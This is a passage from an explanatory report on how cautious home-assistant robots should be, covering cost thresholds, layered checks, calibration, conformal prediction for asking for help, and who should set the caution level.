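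In another study that Zhong and Schmiedel cite, older adults and carers in several countries agreed that autonomy should come first unless safety is at risk. The bathroom case shows that people can accept this rule and still disagree about how much risk is enough to override a refusal.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe other conflicts. Clinicians may want detailed data while residents want strict limits on recording, and staff may welcome automation that saves time while families would prefer more human contact. A relative who buys the robot may also worry more about a missed fall than the person who has to answer its questions all day.

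Older people's wishes also vary with the task. *Assimilation of socially assistive robots by older adults* cites research in which they were fairly open to robots that manage reminders, but less open to robots that help with dressing or bathing. For leisure activities, they preferred people. But some participants in the field study that found shame about robots also thought of their robot as "a member of the family" and expected to miss it.

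Even a reminder that everyone wants can come across badly. A carer in *Stakeholder Insights* imagined a robot that would sit in the kitchen and "just remind them", while another participant said the robot "should know if the person likes being told or asked". "It's time for your tablets" would help one person, but another would take it as an order and might accept the same reminder as a question.

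## Choosing how cautious the robot should be

A false permission and a false block rarely do equal harm, so a designer has to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other. A short calculation can guide that choice if the designer can estimate the harm from each mistake and how likely the robot is to be intruding.

### The cost threshold

Let *p* be the probability that acting now would be inappropriate, *H* the cost of acting wrongly and *M* the cost of wrongly holding back. If a correct decision costs nothing, then:

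- expected cost of acting = *p* × *H*
- expected cost of holding back = (1 − *p*) × *M*

The robot should act when acting has the lower expected cost, which gives the rule:

act only if *p* < *M* / (*M* + *H*)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this threshold. The costs don't have to be money, and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. Only their ratio affects the threshold, so a designer can set the smaller cost to 1 and ask how many times worse the other mistake would be. The costs in this table are invented to illustrate the rule:

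| Action | *H* | *M* | Act only if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a light chat | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| Mention yesterday's mistakes in practice | 20 | 1 | 4.8% |
| Warn that the oven is still on | 1 | 20 | 95.2% |

A single robot needs different thresholds for different actions. For example, if the coaching robot estimates *p* at 10% at ten past six, it may start a chat but shouldn't bring up yesterday's mistakes.

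The oven warning is the reverse case. The robot should speak even when it is 90% sure that it is interrupting, because a needless interruption does little harm and a fire can do a lot. Elkan gives an example in which the cautious choice is to refuse instead, where a bank sensibly declines a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

The threshold can also change with the situation. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's emails and offered to schedule appointments. Unwanted help does more harm when the user is busy with something else, so the program should then be surer before it acts. It should act more readily when the user is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help is then worse. If the robot's owner is absorbed in a book and *H* for a chat rises from 3 to 9, the threshold falls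 from 25% to 10%.

A robot's designer could easily count the pleasure of a chat twice, as a gain when the robot speaks and as a loss when it stays silent. That would double *M* and raise the threshold for a chat from 25% to 40%. Elkan found a similar mistake in a well-known set of loan data, whose costs contradicted each other because they were measured from different baselines.

### What an extra check is worth

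After a bad incident, designers often add another check. Safety engineers call this defence in depth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

Suppose each check stops 80% of bad starts but also 5% of good ones, the checks make their errors independently, and any one of them can block the robot. With three checks, a bad start gets through only if all three miss it, and a good start goes ahead only if all three allow it:

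- bad starts that pass: 0.2³ = 0.8%
- good starts blocked: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

If 10% of moments are unsuitable, 1,000 possible starts include 100 bad ones and 900 good ones:

| Number of checks | Bad starts that pass | Good starts blocked | Share of all blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 45 | 36% |
| 2 | 4 | 88 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 128 | 56% |

With three checks, more than half of the robot's silences are mistakes, even though each check wrongly blocks only one good moment in twenty. The third check prevents about three more bad starts but blocks about 41 more good ones, so it is worth adding only if a false permission is at least 13 times as bad as a false block. Given how bad each error is assumed to be, two checks are better than three for a light chat. For the remark about yesterday's mistakes, three are better than two, but a fourth would do more harm than good.

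Giving every check a veto also wastes information. If exactly one of the three checks raises an alarm, the probability that the moment is unsuitable is only about 7%, because the other two did not raise one. If two raise an alarm, it is about 86%. A gate that blocked a chat only after two alarms would let through about ten of the 100 bad starts but block only about seven of the 900 good ones. If a false permission counts as three times as bad as a false block, the weighted error total would be 38, compared with 100 for two checks that each have a veto. So a designer should usually combine the checks into one estimate of *p*, then compare it with the threshold set by how bad each kind of error is.

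### When the checks fail together

All these figures assume that the checks err independently. That is unlikely in a living room, where dim light and a loud television can interfere with the camera and the microphone at the same time. A third check that used the same camera might fail too.

Suppose that in 5% of unsuitable moments the conditions are so bad that none of the three checks works. The share of bad starts that pass is then:

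0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008 ≈ 5.8%

That is seven times the original 0.8%, and improving the individual checks can't bring it below 5% unless at least one of them starts to work in those conditions.

Engineers have known for decades that separately built systems can fail in the same places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) found the same pattern in checks on software agents. Two similar checks together missed 5.2% of dangerous actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if they failed independently. Two checks of different kinds missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%.

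A heat sensor is therefore likely to add more protection than a second camera, even if the camera is more accurate in good light. The gate can also detect conditions that can make both checks fail together. If the room is dark and the television is loud, for example, it can treat both checks as unreliable instead of taking their agreement as proof that nobody is there.

The one advantage of shared errors is fewer false blocks. If all three checks mistake the same coat for a person, the owner loses one chat, rather than the three they would lose if the mistakes came at different times. At the extreme, three checks that always agree stop 80% of bad starts and 5% of good ones, the same as a single check.

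### When to wait or ask

The robot can also ask the user when it is unclear whether they want help. LookOut did this by using two thresholds for the estimated likelihood that the user wanted an appointment. It acted above the higher threshold, asked the user between the two, and did nothing below the lower one.

For the home robot, suppose that asking "Is this a good time?" costs 0.2 when the owner is free, because it delays the chat, and 1 when he isn't, because the question is itself an interruption. If *H* is 3 and *M* is 1, the cheapest choices are:

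- *p* below 9%: start the chat
- *p* between 9% and 44%: ask
- *p* above 44%: stay silent

This assumes that the owner answers honestly and that the robot understands him. If he doesn't answer, the robot should take his silence as a no, as LookOut did when it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

Waiting for more evidence bothers the owner less than asking a question, but it helps only if the evidence could change the decision. Suppose *p* is 20%, so starting a chat has an expected loss of 0.6. The robot could first listen for another fifteen seconds, using a test that raises an alarm in 90% of unsuitable moments and 20% of suitable ones. Starting only if there was no alarm would reduce the expected loss to 0.22. The wait is worthwhile as long as the delay itself adds a loss of less than 0.38, and fifteen seconds will rarely matter for a chat.

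If *p* were only 1%, an alarm from the same test would raise it to about 4%. The robot would still start the chat, so listening first would not change its decision. After a possible fall, a delay can itself be harmful, so the robot should ask "Are you all right?" immediately.

Designers shouldn't let the base model decide when a robot asks for clarification. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models received instructions to place pieces that were easy to confuse. When they worked from images, GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. All three asked more often when they were less certain, but their overall rates differed so much that a software update could make a robot noticeably bolder without anyone changing its settings.

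### Whether the robot's estimate is accurate

The cost threshold works only if the gate is well calibrated. For example, of all the moments when the gate puts *p* at 20%, about 20% should turn out to be unsuitable. According to the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a designer can use the cost ratio directly as a threshold if the model is calibrated and the data are representative. Otherwise, the designer has to find a good threshold by testing.

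AI models are often badly calibrated. In *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation*, Du, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that can process images, watch videos of people in kitchens and predict what each person would do next. On one set of videos, its first choice was right only about 16% of the time. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 24 percentage points with a single answer. Combining five answers widened the gap to between 60 and 70 points, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

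They also simulated how the method of calculating confidence would affect a gate's decisions. In one scene, a person was about to close a fridge, and the gate let through only predictions with a confidence of at least 0.39. Depending on the method, it let through no predictions, one correct prediction, one wrong prediction or three predictions. The same cut-off could therefore make a robot stay silent, help, make a mistake or ask a question. The researchers didn't test these decisions on a robot.

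Some calibration errors are easy to correct. A program that learned from equal numbers of suitable and unsuitable moments will overestimate *p* in a home where only 10% are unsuitable. Elkan proves how to adjust the estimate, which is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds in this home / odds in the training data)

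If the program puts *p* at 50%, the old odds are 1. The overall odds are 1/9 in this home and 1 in the training data, so the new odds are 1/9 and the corrected *p* is 10%. The robot can then start a light chat that it would otherwise have skipped. The correction assumes that the two kinds of moment look and sound the same in the home as they did in training.

### Asking for help with a guarantee

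Conformal prediction is a way to use confidence scores without assuming they are accurate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) first applied it to robots that plan with language models. In one of the paper's examples, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal.

The language model lists several possible actions, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a confidence to each option, and the robot keeps every option above a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot asks the person to choose.

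The cut-off comes from a calibration set, which in this case contained 400 examples with known correct answers. For each example, the researchers calculated an error score:

error score = 1 − confidence in the correct option

They then sorted the 400 scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st score, because 341 is 85% of 401, rounded up. If that score were 0.9, the robot would keep every option with a confidence of at least 0.1.

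The method works because a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 85% chance of scoring no higher than the 341st example, in which case the robot keeps the correct option. Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky choice of calibration examples.

They tested the method on an arm that sorted toy food and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen:

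| Test | Target | Tasks completed with help | Tasks completed without help | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | 75% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 76% | 51% | 67% of tasks |

The kitchen robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, but it sometimes failed to carry it out, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It also asked for help in two-thirds of tasks. When the researchers replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was worse at these choices, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of tasks. So a poor model can meet the target, but only by asking for help more often.

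Later work has reduced the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, trained a small language model to leave fewer options open while it directed a simulated robot around a grid. Before training, the robot had to ask at every step to meet a target of 95%. The results after training show what a stricter target costs:

| Target | Steps where the robot asked | Missions completed without asking |
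|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% |
| 95% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% |

Raising the target from 95% to 96% added more than a third to the number of questions. A household would soon notice the difference.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, distinguish two reasons a robot may be uncertain. If the instruction is unclear, the robot asks a question, and if none of its planned movements would work, it asks a person to guide its arm. They used 80 calibration examples, 40 test cases and a target of 85%. Asking questions raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points. In a task with a cup, people had to intervene in 6% of steps, compared with 10% and 16% for two earlier methods. The results depended heavily on how the model calculated its confidence. When it reasoned step by step first, the robot sometimes asked a question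 in nearly every case.

Conformal prediction can also help a robot move safely near people. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) uses it to predict the space that a person's body might soon occupy. In tests on recorded movements, the prediction missed 1.6 times in 10,000. The space the robot had to avoid was typically 7.6 times smaller than under the model in ISO 13855, a safety standard for machinery. Better predictions can let a robot work closer to people without hitting them more often.

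### Why homes strain the guarantee

None of these experiments involved deciding whether a robot should start talking to somebody at home. A designer could adapt the method by giving the gate two options, "suitable" and "unsuitable". The robot would start talking if only "suitable" remained, stay quiet if only "unsuitable" remained, and wait or ask if both remained.

However, the guarantee is an average over all moments, which could hide the errors that matter most. If 10% of moments are unsuitable, a robot that always started would be right 90% of the time, so it would meet a 90% target while interrupting at every unsuitable moment. The designer can prevent this by calibrating separately on unsuitable moments. A 95% target then needs at least 19 of them, which means recording about 190 moments, or more than six months of recording at one a day.

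By then, the home may have changed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the guarantee assumes calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Moments at home often aren't exchangeable, because routines shift over the months and a new flatmate can change the sounds of the house overnight. Calibrating in other people's homes is faster, but it introduces differences between households.

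A gate that meets its target on average may still miss it in some conditions. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) criticises the standard method for ignoring how uncertainty depends on operating conditions. For example, a gate that is right 98% of the time in daylight and 70% in the dark could still meet its target, even though most visitors come in the evening.

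The guarantee sometimes holds when the robot's environment changes. Wang and colleagues moved their robot from a grid with keys and balls to one with cars and fire hydrants, and it kept the correct plan among its options in 98.1% of 80 new missions, above the 95% target. But both environments were simple grids with the same kinds of task, so this is weak evidence that the guarantee would hold in a living room.

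A robot can also make its own calibration outdated by learning. Yuan and colleagues recalibrated after their robot learned new movements, because its mistakes had changed. A home robot should also recalibrate after a software update or a move to another room. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and that people answer its questions faithfully. The second assumption fails when an owner says "yes, fine" to be polite.

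### Testing and adjusting the gate

The easiest test is to replay old sensor recordings through a new gate and see which decisions change. This is quick and doesn't disturb anyone, but the recordings can't show how people would have reacted to a different decision. They also cover only situations that have already happened. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how a fault at the Large Hadron Collider in 2008 released helium much faster than the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Similarly, a designer will learn little from a month of quiet evenings about how the gate would perform during a birthday party.

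A designer can next run the new gate in a home without letting it control the robot. In an early version of this, LookOut's manual mode acted only when the user clicked on it, but could display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted. A home robot could similarly log the new gate's decisions and compare some of them with its owner's answers in the evening.

The questions have to cover moments when the gate would have started as well as moments when it would have blocked, and the robot should choose them at random. Suppose that 200 such moments produce these results:

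| Gate | False permissions | False blocks | Total cost if *H* = 3, *M* = 1 | Total cost if *H* = 20, *M* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 6 | 10 | 28 | 130 |
| Strict | 2 | 30 | 36 | 70 |

The lenient gate is better for light chat (28 against 36), while the strict gate is better for remarks that could embarrass the owner (70 against 130). A designer who counted only false permissions would choose the strict gate in both cases.

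Measuring how often a gate makes rare mistakes takes more data than most households can supply. If a gate blocks the robot at 60 out of 60 unsuitable moments, its true rate of false permissions could still be as high as about 5%. Makers therefore have to pool results from many homes to set a sensible default, and then let each household adjust it.

Few owners could say what *H* and *M* should be, but many could answer a question such as "How many missed chats would be as bad as one interruption in front of a guest?" If the answer is ten, the threshold when a guest may be present is 1/11, or about 9%. LookOut let people set either the outcome values or the two thresholds directly. A home robot could also learn from remarks such as "not now" and "you've been quiet today". It would have to prompt remarks of the second kind, because people seldom complain when a robot doesn't start a conversation.

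### Harms that nobody should trade

Some people will object to weighing every harm against benefits. Under the cost threshold, enough pleasant chats can justify a small risk of almost any harm. If revealing a diagnosis to a guest is 1,000 times as bad as missing a chat, the robot may still take the risk whenever *p* is below about 0.1%. The person harmed may also not be the one who benefits. A visiting child gains nothing from a robot that fetches its owner's glasses faster, and never agreed to the risk of a collision.

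A designer can answer this by combining hard limits with an adjustable threshold. The hard limits would work like the safe set that Ramnauth and colleagues borrow from robotics. The robot would first rule out every action that breaks a hard limit, then weigh the drawbacks of the rest. In the dialogue monitor, these limits would be the overlays with the highest rigidity.

Hard limits don't remove uncertainty, though. The only way to guarantee that a robot never embarrasses its owner is to stop it from speaking, and a rule against any risk of touching a child would keep it from ever moving. Hard limits work best when they apply to the robot's own actions. A program can largely enforce a maximum speed near a doorway, or a rule such as "Never mention a diagnosis unless the owner has just raised it." Such rules still cause false blocks, so a designer should keep them for serious harms. Using them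 to prevent every awkward remark would block most of what the robot could say.

### Who sets the level of caution

Meng and Cruz ask whether the user, the organisation that deploys the robot, the platform or a regulator should decide how cautious the robot is. They leave the question open but argue that operators need "a dial they can read and change after an incident" instead of a threshold hidden inside a model.

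The owner has the strongest claim to decide how cautious the robot should be. He lives with the results when it is too cautious or not cautious enough, and he knows his own preferences, such as liking company during the news but not during football. But he can't consent on behalf of his guests. He may also choose a setting on a good day and regret it on a bad one, and an owner with dementia may not remember choosing it.

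A carer may understand the risks better than the owner does, particularly those of a missed medicine or a fall. But carers and the people they look after often want different things, as the dispute over a bathroom camera showed. A tired carer might also make the reminders more frequent to avoid a visit. If the owner can still make his own decisions, a carer should need his agreement to make the robot more intrusive.

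The maker is the only party with data from many homes, so it is best placed to choose the default and test it. But a maker that earns money from frequent use may want a talkative robot, while one that fears bad publicity may prefer a robot that hardly speaks, because false blocks rarely make the news.

A regulator can protect visitors and children, who have no say in the settings, and can stop makers from weakening safeguards to compete. But it can't know when a particular person wants to talk. Meng and Cruz note that a home user may want early offers of help while a clinic may need the robot to wait, so a single legal threshold for starting a conversation would suit few places. Ramnauth and colleagues add that people disagree about what counts as safe.

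The most workable arrangement is probably for regulators to set the hard limits on serious harm, makers to supply a tested default, and the owner to adjust the threshold within those limits. The robot should also tell the owner when somebody else changes a setting. Otherwise, his daughter in another city could make the reminders more frequent, and he would not know why they had increased.
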